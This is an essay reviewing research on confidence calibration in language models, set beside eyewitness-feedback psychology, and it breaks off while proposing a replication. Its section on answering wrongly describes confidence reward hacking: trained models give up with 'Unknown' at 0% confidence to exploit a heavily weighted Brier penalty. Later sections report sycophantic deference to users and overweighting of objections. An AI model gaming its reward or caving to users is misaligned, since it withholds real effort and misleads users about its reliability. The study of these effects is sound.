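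Ma and colleagues object that the combined reward can hurt accuracy. When they trained Qwen3-8B with it, the model's accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination was 32.8%, compared with 40% after training on correctness alone. That exam has only 30 problems, and the average loss across all five sets was about one percentage point. They attribute the loss to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, training it to be right more often will usually make it more confident too, while better calibration requires less confidence.

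They solve this by separating the two rewards. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The reward for correctness changes only how the model produces the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it states its confidence. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. The target for its confidence combines whether that answer was right with the share of the eight attempts that were right, because the share is less subject to luck. Accuracy averaged 60.8%, as good as with the correctness reward alone, and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.128 instead of 0.372.

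Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that this method doesn't use a proper scoring rule, because its penalty is the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the target. Suppose the two parts of the target have equal weight and the model is right in 70% of its attempts. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that couldn't tell which of its attempts were right would get the lowest average penalty by always saying 85%. The good results are therefore evidence that the method worked on these problems, but they don't guarantee that it will work on others.

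### When a model can gain by answering wrongly

Under a proper scoring rule, a model scores best by honestly reporting its confidence in a given answer, but the model also chooses the answer. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its calibration is perfect. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that some combinations of rewards encourage it.

Suppose the Brier penalty has weight k. An honest model with probability q of being right then expects

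q − k·q(1 − q).

A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. For k = 1, an honest attempt has an expected score of q², so trying is never worse than giving up. For k = 2, the expected score is q(2q − 1), which is negative whenever q is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average −0.12 for an honest attempt, so it would score higher by giving up.

The Brier penalty is safe if its weight, k, is no more than 1. Tan and colleagues prove a more general condition for proper scoring rules: when stated confidence is close to zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under the Brier penalty, the right answer then earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0. A logarithmic penalty fails this condition at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as stated confidence approaches zero. Developers can avoid this by keeping stated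 confidence from getting too close to 0% or 100%, if the weight is small enough.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct with several of these rewards. One of their data sets, which they divided by difficulty, was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on medium questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
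| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty, k = 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With k = 2, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected if it stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its responses were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. On one set of maths problems it stopped trying altogether, and accuracy fell to almost zero. Accuracy barely changed on another, easier set, so a reward that permits this behaviour doesn't always produce it.

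Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence isn't obviously dishonest. With k = 2, giving up has a higher expected score than answering when the chance of being right is below 50%, the same threshold Kalai and colleagues would set with a penalty of 1 point per error. But they would state the threshold in the prompt, so a user who wanted a best guess could still ask for one. A model that has learned to give up on hard problems may also stop improving at them, and could be useless despite an excellent ECE.

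### Learning from a record of past confidence

Feedback can also improve a model's confidence without any retraining. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had models play a 50-round game in which they answered multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stated their confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a right answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers put the record of all 50 rounds, with a running note of whether the model had been overconfident, at the start of the prompt for each new question. They also told the model to think step by step.

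Across four models and three sets of questions, average ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of that fall came from the step-by-step reasoning, which reduced ECE to 0.166 on its own, partly by raising accuracy from 64% to 78%. The record alone reduced ECE only to 0.279. Adding the record to the reasoning lowered ECE further, but AUROC fell from 0.692 to 0.677. The record seems to have made the models more cautious overall without making them better at recognising which of their answers were wrong.

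The scoring rule mattered little here. Fang and colleagues also tried a version in which gains and losses rose in proportion to stated confidence. This version isn't proper, although they describe it that way, because a model with a 70% chance of being right would score most by claiming as much confidence as the game allowed. Even so, ECE was only about 0.011 worse than with the proper rule. These models weren't trained to maximise their points, so the useful part was probably the record's information about how often they had been right.

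### A habit and a single decision

A remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect" changes how a witness remembers one decision they have already made. Training covers thousands of answers and gives the model a general tendency, which also affects its responses to questions that were not in the training data.

This changes which kinds of feedback do harm. In Wells and Bradfield's 1998 experiment, every witness in one group heard the same praise, and it inflated their confidence. Equal praise for every response would have no effect on a model, because preference training produces π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)/Z, and adding a constant to every reward multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Praise that varied at random would also mostly average out over enough answers. Approval can teach a model to sound sure only if confident responses get more of it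 than hesitant ones, as they do from the biased reward models described earlier.

Averaging also lets a model learn, from true feedback on 20,000 scored answers, how often it is right when it says it is 90% sure. A witness who was 90% sure learns very little about whether they are usually too confident from finding out that one identification was wrong. REHEARSE comes between the two, since it gives the model a series of verdicts on single decisions and leaves it to draw the general lesson.

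The feedback in verifiable-reward training is also accurate, apart from occasional marking errors, whereas the witness literature mostly concerns praise for mistakes. A police officer who praised only correct identifications would make witnesses' confidence a better guide to accuracy, but rewarding only correct answers made models' confidence a worse guide. The problem in that case is that the score ignores how confident the model is, which has no close equivalent in police lineups.

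### What human approval could still add

Those who defend the parallel can accept all of this evidence, because it shows that models can become overconfident without human approval, not that human approval is harmless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list both RLHF and zero credit for "I don't know" among the causes of poor calibration, and there is no reason why only one should contribute. Raters who can't check an answer still have to choose, so, unlike an answer key, they give approval that has little to do with truth.

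The difference matters when developers try to correct overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and raters approve of all its right answers and two-thirds of its wrong ones. They then approve of 90% of its answers. If developers add a Brier penalty but use the raters' approval as the outcome, the model does best by stating 90% confidence. It is still overconfident by 20 points, even though the scoring rule is proper, because it has learned to predict approval. Scoring confidence solves the problem only where someone can check the answers, and developers often use preference training because nobody can check them.

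Some evidence suggests that the source of the reward affects calibration. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained two models on arithmetic problems, once with an existing reward model of the kind used in RLHF and once with a reward model trained to favour whichever of the language model's own answers had the most decisive token probabilities. With the RLHF reward model, expected calibration error (ECE) rose in all four comparisons, for example from 0.43 to 0.51 for one model on school maths problems. With the self-confidence reward, it stayed about level or fell slightly.

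But this supports the defenders only modestly. Accuracy also fell in all four comparisons with the RLHF reward model, from 54% to 47% in the same example, and that drop accounts for most of the rise in ECE there. The self-confidence reward is also odd evidence for their case, since it favoured confidence directly and did less damage. It may have steered the models towards answers that warranted confidence, just as the bonus for "90% sure" in the earlier example also changed the answers. When the researchers used the same self-generated preferences for DPO instead of PPO, ECE rose in three of the four comparisons, so the training method matters as well as the source of the reward.

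## Whether the knowledge of being wrong is lost or only misreported

After preference training, a model may state wrong answers as firmly as right ones even though its probabilities or internal activations still differ between the two. In that case, the model misreports its confidence, and developers can recover it from the probabilities or activations. If nothing measurable in the model separates right answers from wrong ones any more, the information is lost, and developers can replace it only by training on questions with known answers.

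Psychologists generally treat a witness's original confidence as unrecoverable once feedback has inflated it. If developers can recover a model's original confidence, the comparison with witnesses fails in a way that matters greatly in practice, even if approval inflates confidence in both.

### Whether feedback harms memory of the culprit

Most experiments on feedback ask witnesses how confident they were and how well they saw the culprit, so they can't show whether the memory of the face has changed. Smalarz and Wells (2014) tested this in *Confirming feedback following a mistaken identification impairs memory for the culprit*, a separate study from their experiment on videotaped testimony. The 145 witnesses made mistaken identifications from a lineup without the culprit, and some then heard "Good job! You identified the suspect." The experimenter pretended to have used the wrong lineup,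 told the witnesses to disregard it, and showed them one that included the culprit. Confirming feedback made them worse at recognising the culprit. So did first picking someone who looked unlike the culprit, independently of the feedback.

If praise had only led witnesses to misreport their confidence, they should have done as well on the second lineup as witnesses who heard no praise. They did worse, even after being told to disregard the first lineup.

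Poorer identification doesn't always mean a damaged memory, though. In two experiments reported in *Eyewitness identifications of multiple culprits* (2020), Palmer, Brewer and colleagues showed 557 people a simulated crime with two culprits. Disconfirming feedback after a lineup for one culprit could make witnesses worse at a later lineup for the other. Feedback about one face can hardly erase the memory of another, so it presumably changed something more general, such as how carefully witnesses searched their memory or how willing they were to choose. Confirming feedback might work partly in the same way.

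An Iowa State thesis, *Effects of postidentification feedback misinformation on eyewitness memory for the culprit*, tested memory 48 hours after the feedback. Witnesses who received no feedback did best overall, and disconfirming feedback made witnesses worse at telling the culprit from new faces. The thesis calls this preliminary support for the idea that feedback harms memory.

A similar question arises about memory for events. *Increasing false recognition rates with confirmatory feedback* (2003) starts from the finding that people pressed to invent details about a video often recognise those details as real a week later if the interviewer affirmed them. The affirmation may have changed the memory itself or only what people believe about it. For faces, most of the evidence that praise damages memory comes from one experiment, so it is much weaker than the evidence that praise inflates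 confidence.

### Why nobody can undo the effect in one witness

Even a witness whose memory of the face is intact may be unable to recover their original confidence. According to Smalarz, psychologists agree that there is no good way to "undo" contamination from feedback. The leading explanation is that witnesses never had strong internal cues about how sure they were, so they have little to go back to. Asking witnesses how certain they are before they receive feedback helps only partly. In an experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues, witnesses who did this resisted the feedback at first, but its effect returned after a week.

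A court could try to subtract the effect of praise from a witness's confidence, but it would need to know how large the effect was for that witness. The witness can't reliably tell the court, since those who deny that praise affected them show as much inflation as those who admit it. Other influences, such as preparing for cross-examination, also raise confidence, and Smalarz adds that lawyers can seldom establish which of them occurred, let alone how much each contributed.

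Across a group of witnesses who were all praised, confidence can still help separate the accurate from the mistaken. Lebensfeld and Smalarz found that praise raised average confidence from 51% to 66% among mistaken witnesses and from 75% to 84% among accurate ones. If the ratings follow bell curves, these figures imply that the AUROC fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. A researcher who knew that every witness had heard the same praise could lower all the ratings to correct for it and lose little information. This fall in AUROC is much smaller than the fall from 0.84 to 0.71 implied by Bradfield, Wells and Olson's experiment, and with only about 32 witnesses in each group, chance may explain some of the difference.

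Praise weakened the distinction between accurate and mistaken witnesses more in the judgments of people who watched the testimony than in the ratings. Viewers believed 70% of accurate witnesses and 33% of mistaken ones when the witnesses had not been praised, and 68% and 57% when they had. This broadly replicates the earlier result of Smalarz and Wells.

### Recovering confidence from a model's probabilities

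A court can't question its one witness again without the influence of the praise, but a developer can ask a model the same question many times and read the probability of each possible statement. These measurements are useful in the bonus model from earlier, where a reward for confident wording multiplied the odds of "90% sure" by a fixed factor, which is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

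Suppose a model gets 45 of 50 familiar questions right and 25 of 50 unfamiliar ones. After each answer, it says either "90% sure" or "50% sure". Training then adds 2 to the log-odds that it says "90% sure", without changing its answers.

| | Chance of "90% sure" on familiar questions | Chance of "90% sure" on unfamiliar questions | AUROC of one sampled statement | AUROC of the probability of "90% sure" |
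|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| After training | 97% | 76% | 0.55 | 0.74 |

After training, a user who sees one confidence statement learns less from it, because the model says "90% sure" about most answers. But the model's probability of saying "90% sure" separates familiar from unfamiliar questions as well as it did before. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds turns 97% back into 80% for familiar questions and 76% back into 30% for unfamiliar ones. Someone who can't read the probabilities could estimate them by asking the model to rate the same answer 50 times. It would say "90% sure" about 48 times for a familiar question and 38 times for an unfamiliar one.

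This works only if the bonus is the same for every question. Raters may catch confident errors on familiar topics and miss them on unfamiliar ones, which would make the bonus larger where the model knows least. If training adds 1 to the log-odds for familiar questions and 3.5 for unfamiliar ones, the model's chance of answering "90% sure" becomes 92% on familiar questions and 93% on unfamiliar ones. The order has reversed, and subtracting a single constant can't restore it. In this example, the order survives only if the bonus for unfamiliar questions exceeds the bonus for familiar ones by less than 2.23, the original gap in log-odds.

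A very large bonus, even a uniform one, makes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions hard to recover. Adding 10 to the log-odds pushes both probabilities above 99.98%. The model would then say "50% sure" about once in 9,400 attempts for an unfamiliar question and once in 88,000 for a familiar one, so repeated sampling would be impractical. A developer who had the exact probabilities could still subtract the 10, but small errors in them would hide the difference. This is a realistic concern because some of the trained models described earlier claimed almost complete certainty on nearly every question.

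Training may also change the answers. In the earlier version of the example, where the bonus raised accuracy from 70% to 83%, removing the bonus from the wording would raise the share of "90% sure" answers that are right from 86% to 93%. The recovered confidence would fit the old answers but be slightly too low for the new ones.

### What rescaling can't repair

Developers rarely know the size of a bonus, so they estimate a correction from questions with known answers. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by a number T that developers choose to minimize ECE. A T above 1 lowers confidence. With two options and T = 2, 97% becomes 85% and 76% becomes 64%.

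With two options, this keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Relabelling a model's stated confidence doesn't change it either. After training in the example above, 72% of the "90% sure" answers are right, as are 55% of the "50% sure" ones. Changing the labels to "72% sure" and "55% sure" would reduce ECE to about zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.55.

With more than two options, temperature scaling can occasionally change how answers rank by confidence. At T = 2, an answer at 73%, with 9% on each of three other options, drops to 49%, while an answer at 52%, with 48% on one other option, drops only to 51%. But T is a single number, so it can't be set to move right answers up the ranking and wrong ones down. More flexible corrections can do that, such as the matrix scaling that cut ECE by 40% to 64% in Sahoo's three models, but they have to learn the new order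 from an answer key.

A fall in AUROC is therefore harder to repair than a rise in ECE, provided the AUROC comes from probabilities or repeated samples and not from a single statement. Cox and colleagues measured this more serious kind of fall between the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2. But part of such a loss may come from how researchers draw the samples, because repeating a question in the same wording repeats any bias that wording introduces. Cox and colleagues also found that asking six paraphrases of a question once each gave a better guide to accuracy than asking one version six times, and the answers were no less accurate.

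### Why agreement across samples carries information

Pretraining doesn't require a model to state its confidence, so it isn't obvious why agreement between its answers should match its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. They group answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

If a model gives its most frequent answer 70% of the time on a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of every wording of that answer on those questions would reduce the pretraining loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated, in the sense that these two rates match, exactly when no such improvement remains. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn.

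To make the improvement, the model needs an internal estimate, before it writes the first word, of how likely it is to end up at "Paris". The theory therefore predicts that calibration will hold for short answers and fail when the model reasons step by step, because the answer then depends on reasoning it hasn't yet produced. As predicted, the pretrained models in the experiments were well calibrated when they answered directly but not reliably so when they reasoned first. This means poor calibration can appear without preference training.

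Preference training drops the pretraining loss, so nothing then corrects a mismatch between agreement and accuracy. This doesn't imply that training removes the model's internal estimate of whether its answer is correct.

### When developers can restore calibration

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute aligned models' overconfidence to preference collapse. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, a model that matched them would give the preferred answer 70% of the pair's combined probability. Preference training tends to push this share well above 70%. They argue that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

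They tried two remedies, temperature scaling and further fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers, on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested both on 2,000 other questions from the same sources.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE after fine-tuning | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
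| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the expected calibration error (ECE), even though it uses the answer key only to choose one number. That share of the error was therefore fairly uniform overconfidence. Fine-tuning removed more, but it also taught the models about the subject matter, so some of the gain may come from new learning rather than from recovering what they already knew. ECE doesn't measure whether the ranking of answers improved.

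The temperature also transferred unevenly to a different set of questions, the science exam ARC-Challenge, cutting Vicuna's ECE by 74% but Olmo 2's by only 12%. One would expect this difference if the exaggeration varies with the type of question, as in the example with unequal bonuses.

Xiao and colleagues also examine when calibrating a model reduces its accuracy. Their threshold is the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach with current methods. Below it, a developer can remove the calibration error without losing accuracy. They call this the calibratable regime and place most preference-trained models in it. Above the threshold, some calibration error has to remain. When they trained the Tulu model on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy rose to 83%, but ECE was still 0.090 despite a penalty for miscalibration.

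A model that is right 83% of the time could have an ECE of zero by stating 83% for every answer, like the earlier model that said "70% sure" every time. The threshold is therefore less of a law than it sounds, and the trade-off is better understood as a description of what this type of training produces.

### Signals inside the model

Probabilities and samples are both outputs, and a model's internal activations may contain more information. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether finished chat models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o and three open models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability of each chosen answer, and asked separately for a confidence rating. Then they repeated the questions with an option to decline. Models tended to decline questions on which their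 confidence had been low, and confidence had roughly ten times the effect of other factors, such as the topic of the question.

They also changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, directly. They took its average activations on 25 questions it had answered confidently and subtracted its average activations on 25 it had answered less confidently. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often. All 50 answers were correct, so the difference can't simply reflect whether an answer was right. But they had ranked the questions by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in declining, so the difference may partly represent a readiness to answer. That would make the result less surprising.

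The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probabilities. Activations just before the answer contained information about confidence that neither measure fully captured. This is good evidence that finished models misreport some information they could report accurately. It doesn't show that preference training caused the gap, because the researchers didn't compare the models with their starting checkpoints, and the internal signal may have been stronger before training. Given the falls in AUROC found elsewhere, models most likely lose some of the information during training and misreport much of the rest.

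### Whether hedging words can be decoded

Users seldom see probabilities or activations, but they see words such as "perhaps" and "I think". A model might use these words differently from people but consistently. If "perhaps" always meant 80% confidence, a user could learn that. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They measured confidence in a sentence as the share of other sampled responses that didn't contradict it, then averaged this over all the sentences containing a given hedge.

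A code learned on one set of questions worked fairly well on new questions from the same set, with average errors between 0.08 and 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On other sets, the errors were between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different hedges had similar average confidence, although confidence in individual sentences ranged over nearly the whole scale.

Most of the models ranked their hedges in much the same order from one set to another, partly because unhedged sentences tended to rank highest. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it hardly changed for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. So for many models, whether a sentence is hedged is more informative than which hedge it uses. A user who wants a finer estimate would do better to ask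 the question several times, in different words, and see whether the answers agree.

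## What happens when a model is told mid-conversation that it was right

When a user replies to a chatbot's answer with "Yes, that's correct," the feedback is closer to that in the witness experiment than preference training is, because it follows a single answer. The reply doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can affect only later responses in that conversation, which the model generates from the whole text so far. A model could overreact to such replies even if preference training had not inflated its confidence, so this question needs its own evidence.

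### How far agreement should raise confidence

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, is 60% sure of each, and gets 60 right. A user agrees with 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones, which is 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Of the 78 answers the user agrees with, 69% are right, so the model should be 69% sure of an answer after this user says "yes". If the user agreed equally often with right and wrong answers, a "yes" would carry no information and the model should stay at 60%.

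Disagreement from the same user is much stronger evidence. The user rejects 6 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so only 27% of the rejected answers are right. Because this user agrees so readily, a model should raise its confidence by 9 points after agreement and lower it by 33 after disagreement. A model that reacts more strongly to criticism than to praise is therefore not necessarily wrong to do so.

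If the user then asks how sure the model was before the reply, the correct answer is still 60%, whatever the user said. Confirming feedback changes witnesses' answers to this second kind of question.

A model might also raise its confidence because the user approves, by more than the approval justifies as evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of approval from that of evidence by attributing the same prediction either to the user or to a third party. All six models for which they report this comparison moved further towards the prediction when it was the user's. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Those shifts would raise a probability of 60% to about 62% and 83%, respectively. But the user's opinion was part of the original question, so the comparison didn't test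 how models respond to a verdict on an answer they have already given.

Newer models seem to treat what users say largely as evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took exam questions that two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models had answered correctly, and added a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert, than when it came from the user. A user still had more influence than a neutral third party. Telling the models that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were seeking the user's approval. The experiment measured whether the models changed their answers, not how confident they were in answers the user had endorsed.

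### Showing a model its earlier answer

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how supporting and opposing advice affect a model's confidence. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. On questions of this kind it was right about three-quarters of the time. A second prompt then gave it advice presented as coming from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could make it support Gemma's first answer, oppose it, or give no advice. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". They tested every question under all 36 combinations of these conditions.

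The researchers measured the model's confidence using token probabilities calibrated with temperature scaling. They tracked confidence in the first answer, even if the model later switched. They could also measure that confidence at the start without leaving a trace of the measurement in the conversation. Researchers can't do this with witnesses, because asking them how sure they are may protect them against the effects of feedback.

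Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 21 percentage points. The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The researchers then compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal observer, which combines the model's initial confidence with the adviser's stated accuracy by Bayes' rule.

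| Advice | Gap from ideal confidence, first answer hidden | Gap from ideal confidence, first answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | +21 points |
| Supporting | +5 points | +9 points |
| Opposing | −30 points | +9 points |

The +9 for opposing advice with a visible answer is the net result of two larger errors that partly cancelled out. The model became too confident when it saw its own answer, then gave too much weight to the objection.

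When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, and supporting advice 1.10 times as far. With the answer visible, the figure for opposing advice was still 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. Ratios like these can be unstable when the ideal change is close to zero, but the points at which the model switched answers also suggest an overreaction. With two options, an ideal observer who is p sure of an answer should drop it when the adviser's accuracy a satisfies

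p(1 − a) < (1 − p)a, which simplifies to p < a.

A model should therefore switch to the answer of an adviser with 70% accuracy only when its confidence in its own answer is below 70%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not unless its confidence was above 96%. For an adviser with 60% accuracy, the threshold was 92% instead of 60%. Even for an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, it was 77%.

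The results for supporting advice are less informative about ordinary chats, where the model's answer is visible when the user replies. With the answer visible, the model's confidence was mostly above 90% before any advice, so the experiment can't show how much a "yes" would inflate confidence that started lower. Confidence did start lower when the answer was hidden, and the model then reacted to support almost exactly as it should have.

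Kumaran and colleagues also looked into why a visible answer had such a strong effect. To check whether the model simply copied it, they gave the model an easy task, saying which of two numbers was even, and replaced its right answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not just copying. In another version of the latitude task, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different language model. The effect then disappeared, and the model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

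The larger Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also gave too much weight to opposing advice, by factors of 3.40 and 2.44, compared with 1.26 and 1.08 for supporting advice. Seeing its earlier answer did little to stop GPT-4o from switching after an objection, which it still did 84% of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to keep answers it could see, but the researchers couldn't access its probabilities.

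These models are all old now, and current ones vary widely in how easily they defer. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's conflicting suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. But Opus 5 also accepted only 27% of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so a model that resists mistaken users may also resist useful corrections.

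### Why witnesses and models seem to differ

Praise changes witnesses' recalled confidence more than correction does, which is the opposite of the pattern in Gemma and GPT-4o. This difference is weaker evidence against comparing witnesses with models than it appears, because the witnesses reported how sure they had been, while the researchers measured how sure the models were after the advice. A model could adjust its current confidence correctly after a "yes" and still overstate how confident it was before. Without feedback, the students who watched the bomb video were also much less confident than most of the models, so praise had far more room to raise their ratings.

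The choice of question probably doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, because people can also show it in their present confidence. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people who diagnosed an illness and then heard an AI system's opinion. Agreement raised their confidence substantially, while contradiction barely lowered it on average. But many changed their diagnosis after a contradiction, so some may have been rating their confidence in a new answer, whereas the models always rated their confidence in the first one.

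Kumaran and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have made models too ready to give way to objections. They also point out that sycophancy alone should make a model overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but the models they tested did not overweight agreement. They didn't test any model without RLHF, so the suggestion remains a conjecture. If it is right, preference training makes a model sound surer at first but more ready to give way once someone objects.

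### Confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* isolates the effect of authorship on a model's confidence. Chat software labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the model's. The researchers placed the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for every option of each multiple-choice question, so the models had not necessarily chosen the answers attributed to them.

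Across six open models, average confidence was higher for answers in the model's turn than for answers in the user's turn, by 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and by 27 points when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2 the differences were 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the totals averaged roughly 135% to 243% for answers in the user's turn and 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn. The prompts differed slightly in wording ("your answer" instead of "the answer"), which may account for part of the gap.

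The researchers suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. Witnesses reason similarly when they infer from a correct identification that they must have had a good view. The model's inference counts the same evidence twice, because the model uses the same knowledge to choose an answer and to judge it. In this study, the model often had not chosen the answer itself, because the researchers had chosen it. No one had praised the answer, so a chatbot's confidence may already be inflated before a user first confirms that it is right.

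Confidence doesn't necessarily keep rising as a conversation continues. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models neutral follow-up questions, such as requests for more detail. Over five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 became about 3 percentage points less confident, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed. This evidence is weak because each model answered only 15 questions, and confidence on the factual and technical ones was close to 100% throughout, leaving little room for it to rise.

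### Challenges and corrections over several turns

Persuasion can leave a model confident in a new, wrong answer. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replied to three small models' answers with messages urging them to change those answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) based on token probabilities rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on trivia questions after a single reply, and by 0.14 and 0.10 on two other question sets. In about 24% of the conversations where confidence rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the rise in ECE must come from lower accuracy, since more answers went from right to wrong than the reverse, and the model's confidence did not fall enough to match.

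The result is compatible with Gemma's loss of confidence when opposed, because Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in whichever answer the model gave last. A model can become less confident in its first answer and still be overconfident in its new one.

Agreement among several advisers can change a model's answer without making the model surer of it. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 63% of their right answers, compared with 16% when the peers were split. When all six were right, the models corrected 52% of their wrong answers, compared with 33% when the peers were split. Models that changed their answers reported slightly less confidence after unanimous advice than after split advice. The questions that models first got wrong were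 probably harder, which may explain part of why the models were easier to mislead than to correct.

Feedback that is always true doesn't necessarily help either. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave six models a memory test adapted from psychology. The models first saw word pairs. In some, they repeated the second word, and in others they made one up. Later they judged whether each word had been given to them or was their own, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. In half the runs, the next prompt included feedback on whether the last judgement was right.

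This feedback lowered the models' confidence overall, especially for words they had made up. It raised their accuracy at recognising those words as their own from 38% to 57%, but lowered their accuracy for words they had been given from 76% to 57%. Confidence was 0.06 points higher for right judgements than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. Both differences are tiny on a six-point scale, so confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy in either case.

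Llama 3.3 70B, the best performer without feedback, made better judgements in the shorter test when it was corrected, but the AUROC of its confidence was 0.34. This means it tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, although some of this came from a general difference in confidence between the two kinds of word. In REHEARSE, adding a record of past results to step-by-step reasoning also slightly weakened discrimination.

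Ranjan and colleagues gave feedback on earlier judgements, whereas an officer praises the identification that the witness is later asked about. Their feedback included "wrong" as well as "right", so the fall in confidence doesn't show what steady confirmation would do.

### A direct replication

A search of preprints found no experiment in which a language model is told that its answer was right, whether or not it was, and is then asked how confident it had been before hearing so. *GPT-4's assessment of its performance in a USMLE-based case study* (2024) compared GPT-4's confidence on medical exam questions with and without feedback and found no consistent effect, but it measured current confidence. Qu and colleagues' data should include cases where all six peers backed a model's first answer, right or wrong, but their models also rated only their current confidence.

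A replication could begin with questions that the model gets right about 60% of the time. Many models state more than 90% confidence in almost everything, so the researchers would need one with room to move, such as a model trained with a Brier penalty. The model would answer each question and state its confidence. The researchers would then continue separate copies of the conversation from that point, varying three things:

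- **The reply.** The user says "Yes, that's correct", "No, that's wrong" or simply "Thanks". The researchers assign the reply without regard to whether the answer is right, so that both right and wrong answers receive each one.
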